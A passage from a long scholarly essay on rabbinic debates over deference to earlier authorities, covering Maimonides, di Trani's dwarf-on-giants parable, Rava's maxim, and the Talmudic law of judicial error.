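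Maimonides' account of the Talmud's authority fits this reading well. Neither his appeal to general consent nor his discussion of scattered communities depends on later scholars having weaker minds. He also let a later court's view prevail over a Gaon's if the later view was more reasonable.

The strongest evidence against Kellner is probably in Maimonides' introduction to his commentary on the Mishnah. Maimonides quotes Yohanan's remark about the needle's eye and adds that it is even truer of his own contemporaries, who lack wisdom. This is compatible with Kellner's thesis if Maimonides meant what people of his time had learned, rather than what they were capable of learning. But then he did believe in a decline in learning, and an ordinary, poorly educated judge would still have good reason to hesitate before contradicting Rav Ashi. Kellner's distinction matters most for the exceptional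 scholar, who on this view could equal the ancients.

Orthodox Jews still argue about this belief. In the comments on Cross-Currents' *Trembling Before Rashi*, Natan Slifkin, a rabbi who writes about Judaism and science, rejected the claim that the greater scholarship of earlier generations is a "fundamental axiom". He said Maimonides certainly did not consider it one.

### Dwarfs on the shoulders of giants

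Isaiah di Trani, an Italian Talmudist (about 1180 to 1250, according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Isaiah (ben Mali) di Trani*), accepted that the generations had declined but did not think this barred him from disagreeing with earlier authorities. A correspondent had reproached him for arguing against Isaac of Dampierre, a great French authority of the previous century. Di Trani replied that he was a mere flea beside Isaac's students, let alone Isaac himself, but that he rejected any opinion that seemed mistaken to him and would reject even one from Joshua, Moses' successor.

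To explain how both could be true, he repeated a parable he had heard attributed to "the philosophers". A giant sees farther than a dwarf, but a dwarf on the giant's shoulders sees farther than the giant. Later scholars likewise master their predecessors' wisdom and go beyond it, without being greater themselves. The image came from Bernard of Chartres, a Christian philosopher who died in 1126, and Leiman identifies di Trani as the first Jew to use it.

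Di Trani also defended himself more cautiously, saying he had opposed earlier rabbis only where they disagreed among themselves. He asked, "Can mountains and hills be weighed on scales?" Since nobody can measure which of two great rabbis was greater, a judge has to examine their opinions and follow the one that best fits the evidence. This defense permits much less than the parable does, because a dwarf who sees farther than the giants could correct them even where they all agree.

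Zedekiah Anav, a thirteenth-century scholar in Rome, repeated the parable in his *Shibbolei ha-Leket*. In his version, which Sedley translates in *Dwarves on the Shoulders of Giants*, someone asks the broader question of how a person could dare to challenge the Geonim, whose minds were as open as the doorway of a hall. That comparison is Yohanan's, so Anav's version makes the parable a direct answer to Yohanan's statement of decline in the Talmud.

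In the sixteenth century, Isaac de Leon, a rabbi in Ancona, explained how a dwarf could see farther by quoting the physician Solomon Almoli, who gave two reasons. A later scholar can put all his effort into one topic. He also starts with his predecessors' discoveries laid out before him "like a set table", so he understands more in less time.

In the introduction to a legal work, Jacob of Lissa (d. 1832) wrote that his eyesight was so poor that lifting him onto a giant's shoulders would not help, and he compared his generation to chicks that had not yet opened their eyes. He was apologizing in advance for the criticisms of earlier decisors that he went on to publish.

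The parable of the dwarf on the giant's shoulders works only if later scholars can learn what the earlier ones knew. Almoli thought they could, because it was all in the books. If Abraham is right, the most valuable part of that knowledge was a sense for the law that books do not convey, so a later scholar who has read everything may still not see farther than the earlier ones.

### Whether Acharonim may overrule Rishonim

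In practice, an Acharon usually does not overrule the Rishonim unless at least one Rishon supports him. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator on the Shulchan Arukh, once followed Maimonides against most of the other Rishonim. He wrote that a judge who knows the truth should not decide by counting opinions.

The decline of the generations does not support this convention very well. If later scholars cannot judge the Rishonim, they cannot judge between two Rishonim either, so finding a Rishon who agrees with them should not help. Joseph Caro accepted this consequence. In the introduction to his *Beit Yosef*, which Abraham quotes, he asked who would dare to put his head among "the mountains of God" and decide between them by arguments and proofs, when our minds are too small even to understand their words. Di Trani had also called the earlier rabbis mountains, but he concluded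 that a judge must weigh their arguments because he cannot tell which of them was greater.

Today's reluctance to decide between Rishonim goes back to about Caro's time. In *Autonomy and Authority in Halakhic Ruling*, Abraham finds that the refusal to do so became prominent toward the end of the Rishonim's own period. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian authority, wanted to divide the money in certain cases where great authorities disagreed, asking "who can testify for us" which of them was right. Abraham thinks modern decisors treat such disputes as unresolved because they feel unable to settle them, not because any law forbids it.

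Caro's colleague Isserles was more permissive than Caro. He required only learning and compelling proofs to dispute even the Geonim, so it is difficult to present the convention of deferring to earlier authorities as a rule of the code. Eybeschutz came closer to giving earlier rulings formal force, holding that a defendant in a money case cannot rely on an opinion that Caro and Isserles had both ignored, because the Divine Spirit had guided them. But that protects two sixteenth-century authorities rather than the Rishonim as a group.

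Joseph B. Soloveitchik, a leading American Orthodox thinker of the twentieth century, reportedly based the convention on acceptance, as Maimonides had done for the Talmud. The source is a reader's comment on *The authority of earlier generations, Part 1 of 2*, a post by Mordechai (2014), which relays what a student of Soloveitchik's said in a lecture. On this account, Jews accepted the Shulchan Arukh, together with Caro's *Beit Yosef* and the commentaries printed around the text, as the center of legal study. An Acharon may contradict these works, but he has to prove his case, and he can cite a Rishon as proof. The convention is then a burden of proof rather than a barrier, which explains why one supporting Rishon makes such a difference.

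Slifkin denies that later Jews canonized the Rishonim the way the Rishonim had canonized the Talmud. Abraham has taken both sides of this question. In his lecture on decline, he says the public accepted a rule against disputing the Rishonim. In *Early and Later Authorities*, he tells a questioner that Jews accepted the Talmud but not the Rishonim, and elsewhere he says he allows himself to disagree with earlier authorities when he is sufficiently convinced. The second position fits his view of decline better, because the superior intuition he attributes to the Rishonim gives them only the authority of experts.

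Bleich observes that most rulings today come from rabbis who consider themselves unqualified to hold an independent opinion or have no firm view on the question. They choose among earlier opinions by rules such as following the majority. But a qualified scholar who has formed his own view with conviction need not worry that others opposed it. According to Grossman, most recent decisors will not oppose a large group of much earlier Rishonim or Acharonim, but may disagree with individual decisors of the previous century.

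Several famous Acharonim went much further. Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish authority, wrote that since Ravina and Rav Ashi there had been no tradition to follow any particular Gaon or later scholar, only to follow whoever had decisive proof from the Talmud. He ruled against Maimonides on a detail of the Temple's bird offerings, although one leading Rishon had supported Maimonides and another, who usually criticized Maimonides sharply, had not objected. Jacob Emden, in the eighteenth century, said he would point out errors even in men a thousand times greater than himself. He also passed on a saying that nobody should issue rulings until he has the power to erase a clause from the Shulchan Arukh.

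The Vilna Gaon showed what Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli rabbinical college, calls "extreme independence" from earlier authorities. His student Hayyim of Volozhin reported that the Gaon had warned him not to show favoritism in his rulings, even toward the Shulchan Arukh. The printed edition of Hayyim's responsum left out the words about the Shulchan Arukh.

Admirers of the Vilna Gaon sometimes excuse his disagreements with the Rishonim by calling him a "throwback", an Acharon with the stature of a Rishon. The reader who described Soloveitchik's view points out that this excuse makes sense only if deference depends on ability. If a formal rule barred disagreement with the Rishonim, he would need a formal exception, however brilliant he was.

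Feinstein told Menashe Klein, a rabbi who wanted to rule against him, that even a lesser scholar may disagree with a greater one. His 1934 responsum on contradicting the Acharonim and some of the Rishonim concerned a woman who could not remarry because she was still bound to her husband. In such a case, he wrote in The Jewish Star's translation, a decisor who believes he can free the woman must do so even against earlier authorities, and is forbidden to be too humble.

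## The judge's duty to rule by what he sees

Rava, a fourth-century Amora, did not want his students to follow a ruling of his if they could refute it. He explained that a judge has only what his own eyes see. This remark ends a discussion in the Talmudic tractate Bava Batra (130b–131a) about how a student learns the law.

### Learning the law from a case

The discussion begins with the view of Yohanan ben Beroka, a Tanna, that a father may leave his estate to whichever of his sons he chooses. Rabbi Zerika reported that Judah ha-Nasi had declared this to be the law. Rabbi Abba corrected him, saying that Judah had ruled that way in an actual case. According to the explanation in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 130b*, Zerika thought a general statement was the better source of law, while Abba preferred a decided case.

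As the footnotes to the Soncino edition of the *Babylonian Talmud* point out, other circumstances may have led Judah to his decision, so one case would not prove that ben Beroka's view is always the law. But a teacher in a theoretical discussion may give an answer he has not thought through, while a judge who acts on his view at least shows that he is sure of it.

The Talmud then quotes a baraita that forbids a student to derive the law from either a statement or a case until his teachers tell him that it is law for practice (halakhah le-ma'aseh). After that he may act on it, "provided that he does not compare between cases". Asi asked his teacher Yohanan, the third-century Amora, whether his students should act on what he told them the law was. Yohanan likewise told them to wait until he said that he meant it for practice.

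Nobody could obey a general ban on comparing cases, and the Talmud immediately objects that scholars compare them throughout the Torah. Rav Ashi therefore limited the ban to tereifot, animals with wounds that will kill them within twelve months, which Jews may not eat. An animal may die from a cut on one side of an organ but survive a cut on the other, so a ruling about one wound can't be applied to another. Scholars may still compare cases in other areas of law. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Batra 130a-b* (2017) explains that Meir Abulafia, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, thought they had to, because no law book can cover every situation.

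It can be hard to know what a past case established. Samuel ben Meir, the twelfth-century commentator known as Rashbam, wrote that students often mistake the reason for a ruling. Yom Tov of Seville, a later commentator, added that the judge may have been making a one-time exception. In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Mark Washofsky connects Rashbam's comment with the fact that Jewish courts did not generally have to explain their decisions, though a litigant could ask for the grounds in writing. A student who saw only the outcome had to guess the judge's reasons.

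The baraita is still stricter than the Talmud's usual practice, which accepts as law many teachings that nobody labeled as practical. The thirteenth-century commentator Menachem Meiri noticed that the Geonim quoted it with one letter changed. Instead of warning against learning the law from a statement (talmud), their version warns against learning it from a student (talmid), who may not have looked into the matter fully. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Batra 130* suggests that this may be the original text, since scribes often confused the two Hebrew letters. The warning about decided cases is the same in both versions.

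### Rava's instruction

Rava told Rav Papa and Rav Huna, son of Rav Joshua, that if they received a written ruling of his and saw an objection to it, they should not tear it up before coming to see him. He would give them his reason if he had one, and withdraw the ruling if he did not. After his death, they should still not tear it up, because he might have given them a reason had he been there. But they should not learn from it either, because "a judge has only what his eyes see", as Hadran's *Bava Batra 131* translates it.

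Rava's advice for after his death depends on his students being unable to ask him for his reasons. They must allow that he may have had a good reason for his ruling, so they do not destroy the document. But they cannot decide a new case by an argument they have never heard, so the old ruling has no force there.

Rava was speaking to two trained scholars who had found what looked like a refutation of his ruling. He did not tell them to disregard his rulings in general, and he did not discuss a ruling that they merely doubted or could not follow. He was also their teacher and, like them, an Amora, so his words do not show that they could have treated a Tanna's ruling the same way.

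### Facts or legal opinions

The same sentence appears in two other Talmudic passages, neither of which concerns a ruling by an earlier scholar. One is Sanhedrin 6b (translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Weight of Decisions*). King Jehoshaphat warned his judges that they judged for God and not for man (II Chronicles 19:6). A judge who takes this seriously may ask why he should take on such trouble. The sages answered with the rest of the verse, that God is with the judges in the matter of judgment, and added that a judge has only what his eyes see. This reassures a nervous judge that he need only decide honestly on what is before him.

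In Niddah 20b, the sentence is about literal eyesight. Sages inspected the color of blood to decide whether a woman was ritually impure. According to a baraita, a sage looking at a dried stain has to judge the color he sees, and should not say that it would certainly have been impure when moist.

Both passages support reading the maxim narrowly, as a rule about facts and honest effort. A judge must do his best with the evidence he has, and he is not to blame for what he could not have known. On this reading, the maxim does not help a judge decide whether he may disagree with Maimonides.

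Bava Batra supports a broader reading of the rule, as one about independence from earlier legal opinion. Rava's students see a flaw in his ruling, and he does not suggest that they know more than he did about the facts of the case. Writers who defend judicial independence therefore rely on this passage, often together with the saying that Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his.

The two readings can be hard to separate in practice. One modern scholar whom Washofsky quotes uses the maxim to explain why a rabbinical court's decision does not bind other courts, because the decision arose from a particular set of facts. Rashbam similarly worried that a judge who copies an old ruling may be copying a response to circumstances he never saw.

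### The case for independence

Asher ben Jehiel held that a judge who knows of a Gaon's ruling and finds it unconvincing may depart from it, provided he can support his own view with evidence that persuades his contemporaries. Asher was arguing against Abraham ben David, a twelfth-century Provençal scholar, who had written that "we do not have the authority" to dispute a Gaon's ruling based on our own opinion. Washofsky points out that the remark was out of character, because Abraham ben David had made his name by departing from the Geonim's understanding of the Talmud.

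Asher also disliked the way Spanish judges relied on Maimonides' code. He complained that Maimonides wrote as if he were a prophet, giving the law without sources or arguments. He warned that people who ruled from the code without checking the Talmudic source were likely to misunderstand or misapply it.

Joel Roth, an American Conservative scholar of Jewish law, calls Rava's maxim the sine qua non of halakhic jurisprudence and its "ultimate judicial guide", according to Washofsky. As *The Search for Liberal Halakhah* describes Roth's view, the maxim authorizes judges to use their own discretion, so later scholars may challenge any earlier sage's ruling outside the settled law of the Talmud if they can support their view with sources and reasoning.

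Judah Loew of Prague, the sixteenth-century scholar known as the Maharal, valued independence for a different reason. Abraham's *Philosophy of Halakha* discusses the Maharal's attack on scholars who rule by citing the Mishnah or a code without working out the reasons. The Talmud calls such people destroyers of the world. The Maharal insisted, against Rashi, that this applies even when their rulings are correct, because the world stands on an understanding of the Torah's reasons. He admitted that a scholar who works from the Talmud may reach the wrong answer. But he adapted the maxim that a judge must rule by what he sees, writing that a sage has only what his intellect gives him. He held that God prefers the scholar who errs through analysis to the one who follows a single code "like a blind man on the road".

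Several other early critics of the Shulchan Arukh, including the Polish authority Joel Sirkes, opposed ruling directly from it because they feared that judges who did not understand the reasons behind its rulings would make mistakes. A sufficiently reliable code would resolve their objection but not the Maharal's.

Michael Abraham takes a position about as strong as the Maharal's. He argues that a qualified scholar who has considered a greater authority's opinion and remains unconvinced must follow his own judgment, even if the greater authority is probably right. As evidence, he cites the Talmud's explanation of why the law does not follow Rabbi Meir: his colleagues could not fully understand his reasoning. If the law required scholars to defer to the greatest among them, Meir's brilliance would have been a reason to accept his rulings.

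Abraham also cites the Magen Avraham, a seventeenth-century commentary on the Shulchan Arukh, which permits a person to attribute a statement to a great scholar so that people will accept it. Abraham argues that this would lead listeners astray if they had to obey great scholars automatically, so the permission must assume that they will only take the statement more seriously. By contrast, the man who forged a missing part of the Jerusalem Talmud caused outrage in eastern Europe because, Abraham says, the Talmud does bind people. The argument about the Magen Avraham is ingenious but not very strong, since the point of using the scholar's name is to get people to accept the statement.

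A larger difficulty for both the Maharal and Abraham is that a judge decides for other people. A scholar who makes a reasoned mistake when ruling for himself bears the consequences, but a litigant who loses his house because of a judge's reasoned mistake gets nothing from the judge's intellectual independence. Asher's version avoids much of this difficulty because it requires the judge to convince his contemporaries and treats independence as a way of finding the correct law.

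### Ibn Adret and the sages of the age

Solomon ibn Adret, Asher's contemporary in Barcelona, replied to a questioner who cited Rava's maxim in favor of judicial discretion. As Washofsky reads the reply (responsum 2:322), ibn Adret was not persuaded and preferred to see the sages of his time as the equivalent, at least metaphorically, of the ancient Sanhedrin. Roth thinks the responsum gives past rulings less weight than Washofsky's reading suggests, though Washofsky allows that he and Roth may differ more in emphasis than in substance.

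The comparison greatly weakens the maxim. If the leading sages of an age have the Sanhedrin's authority, a judge who disagrees with them may teach his own view but may not rule by it, even if he clearly sees a flaw in their reasoning.

But the comparison is weak if taken literally, because the scholars of medieval Europe had no ordination and never sat together as one court. The *Sefer ha-Chinukh*, a medieval Spanish work on the commandments, extends the Torah's command to obey the Sanhedrin to the sages of every generation, but Abraham finds this strange and contrary to the plain language of the Torah.

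Washofsky's own case against Roth rests mostly on what judges did. Although Maimonides gave later courts much freedom, he said that he disagreed with Isaac Alfasi, the eleventh-century codifier, in no more than ten places. Some Sephardic communities made a custom of following Asher's rulings, although Asher had opposed that way of deciding the law. After Asher died, Toledo adopted a rule to follow Maimonides except where Asher disagreed, and Asher's son Judah criticized the rule. Washofsky concludes that judicial discretion cannot be the basic principle of Jewish law.

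This evidence shows that judges rarely departed from earlier rulings, but they could still have been free to do so. Washofsky grants that Jewish law has no formal doctrine of binding precedent. His objection succeeds against Roth's claim that discretion drives the system, but it does not prove that a judge who departs from his predecessors has broken a rule.

### Fisch's two schools

The Israeli philosopher Menachem Fisch believes that the sages were already divided over whether anyone may revise inherited law. In his book *Rational Rabbis*, which he summarizes in *Berakhot 19b*, he calls the two sides traditionalists and antitraditionalists. Traditionalists held that no court, not even the Sanhedrin, could overturn an existing ruling, so new law could only fill gaps. Antitraditionalists thought that each generation had a religious duty to review the law and correct its defects.

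Fisch finds both views in early explanations of why the sages recorded minority opinions they had rejected. According to the Mishnah, they did so in case a future court wanted to adopt one. The Tosefta, a companion collection, preserves the opposite reason, that they did so to keep those opinions rejected forever.

Fisch makes a bolder claim about the Babylonian Talmud, which contains more than 1,100 confrontations between an Amora's view and an apparently contrary Tannaitic source. He observes that when the Talmud resolves such a conflict, the older text usually has to change. This is so even though the Talmud looks traditionalist, since it pronounces the Amora's view problematic in more than sixty cases and never openly pronounces the Tannaitic source refuted.

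His main example concerns Rav, who ruled that a man who finds a forbidden mixture of fabrics in his clothes must take them off even in the street. Rav reasoned that human dignity gives way where someone would profane God's name. The Talmud raises five Tannaitic sources against this ruling. In one, mourners returning from a burial take a ritually impure path, and even priests, who must avoid such impurity, go with them out of respect. Rabbi Abba answered that the path crossed a kind of burial ground that is impure only under rabbinic law.

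Another source teaches that human dignity is so great that it overrides a prohibition in the Torah. Rav bar Shaba took this to mean only the prohibition on deviating from what the judges teach. His colleagues laughed, because that prohibition is in the Torah too. Rav Kahana defended him by explaining that the rabbis' own ordinances get their authority from that verse, and that the rabbis waived them for the sake of dignity. All five sources end up with a narrower meaning, and Rav's ruling stands. Fisch concludes that the editors favored revision and deliberately disguised it.

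The same pattern also fits Bazak and Fischer's explanation of the Amoraim's forced readings, which requires only an agreement not to contradict the Tannaim openly. Fisch's explanation also requires that the editors thought revision was right in principle, which their forced readings alone cannot prove. Rav is also an awkward example because the Talmud elsewhere treats him as a Tanna who may dispute other Tannaim, though nobody in this passage defends him on that ground.

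### Who may judge independently

Even the strongest defenders of independence limit it to judges who can decide by proof. Asher wrote that when two earlier authorities disagree, a judge may not simply pick the one he likes, and that if he does, "such is a false judgment". He has to work out the answer from the texts. If he cannot, Asher wrote, he must leave disputed property with whoever has it.

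According to the treatise *Kuntres ha-Sefeikot*, a defendant can rely on an authority who supports him only if the judge has no view of his own. A judge who has reached a conclusion applies it, whichever authorities the defendant cites.

Joseph Caro declined to decide between the Rishonim by proofs, both out of humility and for practical reasons. The medieval commentaries were already full of proofs for every side, and weighing them on each question would have taken far too long. Instead, as Washofsky explains, he followed the majority among Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher in most cases.

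Abraham sets a lower standard in his lecture *Autonomy*. He argues that a judge needs the skill and maturity to decide, but need not equal the medieval authorities. He accepts that many students are not ready and that anarchy would follow if they all ruled independently, but he also blames their training. Examinations for rabbis and rabbinical judges mostly test whether candidates can recite the codes and commentaries from memory. Abraham would test whether they can reach a reasoned position of their own, even one the examiners reject.

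## When a mistaken ruling is reversed

The Mishnah gives two different rules for when a judge gets the law wrong in a money case. One passage, in tractate Sanhedrin, lets the court reverse its decision in favor of either side. In the other, which JTS's *Bekhorot 4:4* translates, the decision stands and the judge compensates the loser out of his own pocket. If a court had appointed him, he owes nothing.

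The Amoraim offered several ways to reconcile the passages (Sanhedrin 33a in the *Babylonian Talmud*). Rav Joseph thought an expert judge could take back his decision but a layman could not. Rav Nachman thought reversal required a greater court than the first. Rav Chisda thought it depended on whether the judge had personally taken the money from one party and given it to the other. Rav Sheshet distinguished between kinds of mistake, and later law rests mainly on his answer.

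### Two kinds of error

In Rav Sheshet's view, a ruling is void if the judge erred in explicit law (to'eh bi-devar mishnah), and the court decides the case again. If he erred only in weighing opinions (to'eh be-shikul ha-da'at), his ruling stands.

The Hebrew term for explicit law means "a matter of Mishnah", but the category extends beyond the Mishnah. Ravina asked Rav Ashi whether it included the teachings of Hiyya and Oshaia, to whom tradition attributes the Tosefta, and Rav Ashi said yes. Ravina then asked about Rav and Samuel, who were Amoraim, and finally about laws that he and Rav Ashi had stated themselves. Rav Ashi replied, "Are we then reed cutters in the bog?", meaning that their own laws counted too. A ruling is therefore void if it overlooks any settled law in the Talmud. Meiri also included conclusions that follow necessarily from the text, according to AllDaf's *Sanhedrin Daf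 33*.

Rav Papa explained erring in weighing opinions with a case in which two Tannaim or two Amoraim disagree and nobody has declared which of them the law follows. The judge errs if he rules like one of them when the general practice (sugya de-alma) follows the other. In Sefaria's translation, "general practice" means that most judges rule the other way. The printed Talmud has a slightly different phrase, which can also refer to the direction of the Talmud's own discussion, but Washofsky writes in his notes in *Re-examining progressive halakhah* that the Geonim, the medieval commentators and the manuscripts favor "general practice". A Talmudic discussion no longer changes, but the practice of judges can, so if the phrase refers to practice, a ruling that was acceptable in one century could be an error in the next.

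Washofsky says that a judge errs by disagreeing with other judges on an open question because litigants reasonably expect him to decide as most judges in their community do, and he shares this expectation. Maimonides describes the erring judge as someone who did not know that the other opinion had become universal practice, which implies that he would have followed it if he had known. Abraham considers two explanations. General practice may bind because people have accepted it, or it may only be evidence of which opinion is correct. He prefers the second explanation, which would allow a sufficiently good argument to show that the general practice was mistaken.

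The rule is stricter in capital cases, where a court may reverse a conviction but not an acquittal. Yohanan made an exception for an acquittal based on a mistake about a law that even the Sadducees accepted, saying that a judge who got such a law wrong should go back to school. The Sadducees were an ancient party that rejected the rabbis' oral tradition, so a law they accepted was plain in the biblical text.

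### Expertise and consent

Rabbi Tarfon once declared a cow unfit to eat because it had no womb, and the owner fed it to the dogs. The sages at Jabneh then permitted such animals. A physician named Theodos had told them that the Alexandrians cut out the womb of every cow and sow before it left the city, so that nobody else could breed it. Tarfon assumed he would have to sell his donkey to compensate the owner, but Akiva told him that a publicly recognized expert is exempt from paying.

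The Talmud finds two reasons in Akiva's reply why Tarfon did not have to pay. First, Tarfon had overlooked a mishnah that permits eating an animal without a womb, so his ruling had no force, and the owner was unlucky to have acted on it. Second, even if Tarfon had erred only in weighing opinions, his expertise would have exempted him.

According to dafyomi.co.il's *When Must a Judge Pay for His Mistake*, the Nimukei Yosef, a medieval commentary, justifies the expert's exemption because the Torah obliges him to hear cases, so his mistake resembles an accident. The sages also let laymen judge loan cases so that people would keep lending, but did not exempt them automatically. Lenders would have little confidence in untrained judges who did not have to pay for their mistakes. Rav and Samuel advised anyone who wanted to judge without being liable for mistakes to get permission from the exilarch,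 the political head of Babylonian Jewry.

The parties could also release the judge from liability. Under a rule in the Tosefta, litigants who tell a judge that they want only his opinion, and accept it in advance, cannot back out. In *Shikul ha-Da'at* (2022), an article on judicial discretion, Haim Shapira argues that judges were eager for such consent. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, two men asked Yose ben Halafta to judge them by Torah law. He answered that he did not know Torah law, called on the One who knows people's thoughts to punish them, and told them to accept whatever he said. Shapira thinks the men had insisted on Torah law so that they could sue Yose if he made a mistake.

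However, agreeing on a judge does not always mean accepting his mistakes. Under Maimonides' code, a layman may have to pay for an error in weighing opinions even if both parties chose him to judge them by Torah law.

### A deposit of 200 zuz

Suppose a man dies and leaves 200 zuz (ancient silver coins) on deposit with a neighbor. His widow claims the money for her ketubah, and his sons claim it as his heirs. Tarfon would give it to whoever is at the greatest disadvantage, which Yohanan took to mean the widow. Akiva would give it to the sons, because a widow must swear an oath before she collects and heirs need not. Akiva added that a judge may not show pity in law. Here the judge follows Tarfon and awards the money to the widow.

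The sum is invented, but judges once followed Tarfon's view, and Resh Lakish reversed their decision (Ketubot 84b in the *Babylonian Talmud*). Yohanan objected that Resh Lakish was treating Akiva's view as if it were Torah law. The Talmud says that both men would reverse an error in explicit law. One explanation it gives is that they disagreed about how binding the rule is that favors Akiva's opinion over a colleague's. If the rule is settled law, the judges overlooked it and their ruling is void. If judges are only meant to lean toward Akiva, they erred in weighing opinions.

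If the error is in explicit law, the widow returns the 200 zuz to the sons. Maimonides (Laws of Sanhedrin 6:1, in *Judicial Error and Its Consequences*) adds that if she has gone overseas with the money, or is too powerful for the court to compel, the judge owes the sons nothing, because he did not mean to cause a loss. Asher ben Jehiel disagreed and would make the judge pay, according to the notes in Sefaria's *A Judge Who Erred, When He Retracts and When He Pays*.

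If the error is in weighing opinions, Maimonides' answer depends on who the judge was and what he did:

| The judge | The 200 zuz | If the widow cannot return it |
|---|---|---|
| An expert with official permission, or one both parties accepted | She returns it | The judge owes nothing |
| An expert with neither permission nor acceptance, or a layman both parties accepted, who only announced the ruling | She returns it | The judge pays the sons 200 |
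| The same expert or layman, if he handed her the money himself | She keeps it, and the judge pays the sons 200 | Does not arise |
| A layman the parties had not accepted | There was no valid ruling, so she must return it | The judge pays the sons 200 |

If the parties did not accept a layman as their judge, his ruling is void even if he got the law right. Maimonides classes him with "men of force" rather than judges. If he wrongly handed the 200 zuz to the widow himself, he must pay the sons and then try to recover the money from her.

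Maimonides' scheme combines Rav Sheshet's distinction with Rav Chisda's. Alfasi had also relied on Chisda, and Nachmanides defended Alfasi partly by arguing that Ravina, a much later Amora, had worked out Chisda's answer. Asher rejected this approach. He pointed out that the same passage of the Mishnah exempts the expert and says that a mistaken ruling stands, so the expert's ruling must stand too. In his view, if an expert errs in weighing opinions, the widow keeps the 200 zuz and nobody compensates the sons.

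A judge who made such a mistake could normally go on judging. The Tashbetz, a late medieval collection of responsa, reasons that even the greatest Tannaim erred. A judge who made many mistakes because he studied carelessly might lose the right to sit alone, but he could still sit on a panel of three.

### Rulings made after the Talmud

Rav Ashi's answer to Ravina left open the status of rulings made after their time. Suppose the Talmud had not settled the widow's case, and a Gaon had later ruled for the sons. A judge who has never heard of the Gaon's ruling gives the widow the 200 zuz.

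Zerahyah Halevi, a twelfth-century Provençal scholar, reported that an unnamed sage of an earlier generation held that judges no longer make errors in weighing opinions, because the Talmud and the Geonim have decided all the law and every judge can find it. On this view, any mistake is an error in explicit law, so the judge's ruling is void and the widow returns the money.

Zerahyah was not convinced. He counted a mistake as an error in explicit law only if the Mishnah or the Talmud proves the mistake explicitly and beyond doubt. If the Geonim reached a ruling by their own judgment, without a clear Talmudic source, he gave it the status of general practice. A judge who contradicts it has erred in weighing opinions, and the widow may be able to keep the money. Meiri agreed with Zerahyah.

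Abraham ben David, known as Rabad, agreed with the unnamed sage. He held that a judge errs in explicit law if he did not know the Gaon's ruling and would have changed his mind on hearing it. He was inclined to say the same of a judge who knows the ruling but rejects it because of his own opinion, unless there is a well-known difficulty with the ruling.

Scholars have tried to reconcile this with Rabad's own frequent departures from the Geonim. The historian Haym Soloveitchik suggests Rabad meant only that scholars almost never discard the Geonim's teaching. Washofsky's notes to *Taking Precedent Seriously* instead attribute the remark to the bad relations between Rabad and Zerahyah. It comes from a book in which Rabad set out to attack Zerahyah wherever he could, perhaps even with arguments he would not have followed himself.

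Asher ben Jehiel agreed with Rabad about the judge who did not know the ruling, but not about the judge who knew it and disagreed. If a judge learns of the Gaon's ruling and admits that he would have followed it, his decision is void. Washofsky notes that Asher applied this even to rulings by scholars of the judge's own generation, so the earlier ruling need not be old or especially authoritative. But a judge who knows the ruling and rejects it with proofs that persuade his contemporaries has made no error, and the widow keeps the 200 zuz. Asher noted that later Amoraim had disagreed with earlier ones in the same way.

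Under Asher's rule, a judge's decision can be void if he had never heard of a precedent against it, but not if he had read the precedent and refuted it. Abraham explains this by comparing the void decision to a sale based on a mistake. The decision is void because the judge lacked information that would have led him to a different conclusion, not because of the Gaon's authority. It would also be void if the judge changed his mind after reading the Mishnah Berurah, an influential commentary of around 1900, though nobody thinks that commentary has the authority of the Mishnah.

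Maimonides has a similar rule for settlements. If a judge wrongly orders a man to swear an oath, and the man pays his opponent to avoid swearing, he can later cancel the settlement, even if the parties confirmed it by a formal act. He agreed to pay only because he thought he owed an oath.

Abraham's comparison works well if the Gaon's arguments would have persuaded the judge. But a judge might defer to the ruling merely because it came from a Gaon. He too would have ruled differently had he known of it, and in his case the Gaon's authority does explain why the decision is void. Asher's test can therefore give earlier rulings more power over a deferential judge than over a confident one.

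### Whether this makes precedent binding

In *Taking Precedent Seriously*, Washofsky uses the law of judicial error as the first of three arguments that past rulings constrain judges more than the theory of judicial independence suggests. A judge who unknowingly departs from general practice on a question the Talmud left open has still erred, and he may have to pay compensation. Asher says that a judge who cannot decide by proof and rules against most scholars has erred in weighing opinions. Since most judges do not think they can decide by proof, Washofsky concludes that most departures from precedent will count as errors.

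This is a strong argument about ordinary judges. Maimonides' code supports it more directly than Washofsky's usual account does. In that account, a ruling against general practice stands and the judge pays, whereas under Maimonides' rules the court usually takes the money back. There were no regular courts of appeal, so judges normally did this when they learned of their own mistake.

The argument is weaker for a judge who knows the earlier rulings and can answer them. The judge who errs in Maimonides' account did not know the general practice, and the one in Asher's could not defend his departure from it. Of the four medieval opinions, only Rabad's clearly treats a deliberate and reasoned departure as an error. At least in Asher's version, the law of error requires a judge to find out what earlier authorities said and to have an answer to it.

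Hanina Ben-Menahem, an Israeli legal scholar, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Talmud's discussion of error. He argues that the discussion is compatible with letting a judge depart even from settled law when he sees fit. Shapira finds support in the Talmudic sources for several positions, including the view that a judge bound to apply Torah law has no discretion.

A judge's freedom also depends on how much law counts as explicit, and that category kept growing. When Joseph Caro adopted Maimonides' rule in the Shulchan Arukh, he added the codifiers' rulings to those of the Mishnah and the Talmud, though Isserles' gloss preserved Asher's permission to disagree with the codifiers. In the seventeenth century, the German rabbi Yair Bacharach held that any statement of law by Caro was explicit law if Caro's successors did not dispute it. According to a Hebrew note that Sefaria reproduces,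 Bacharach did not know what an error in weighing opinions would look like in his own day. The unnamed sage had said much the same some five hundred years earlier, when the books of the Geonim seemed to settle everything.

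## Where the rule that the law follows later authorities came from

In Rav Papa's example of an error in weighing opinions, two sages disagree and the Talmud does not choose between them. Rabbinic works record conflicting opinions side by side, often without indicating which one to follow, as Hidary notes in *Dispute for the Sake of Heaven* (2010). Judges who wanted to use the Talmud as a lawbook therefore needed rules for choosing a side. The rule that the law follows later authorities (hilkheta ke-batrai) began as one of these rules.

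### Rules for choosing between sages

Most decision rules name particular sages. Yohanan taught that the law follows Judah against Meir and Jose against Judah, and therefore also Jose against Meir. The law follows Rav against Samuel in ritual prohibitions, and Samuel against Rav in money matters. It follows Rava against his colleague Abaye except in six cases, which students remember by a Hebrew mnemonic.

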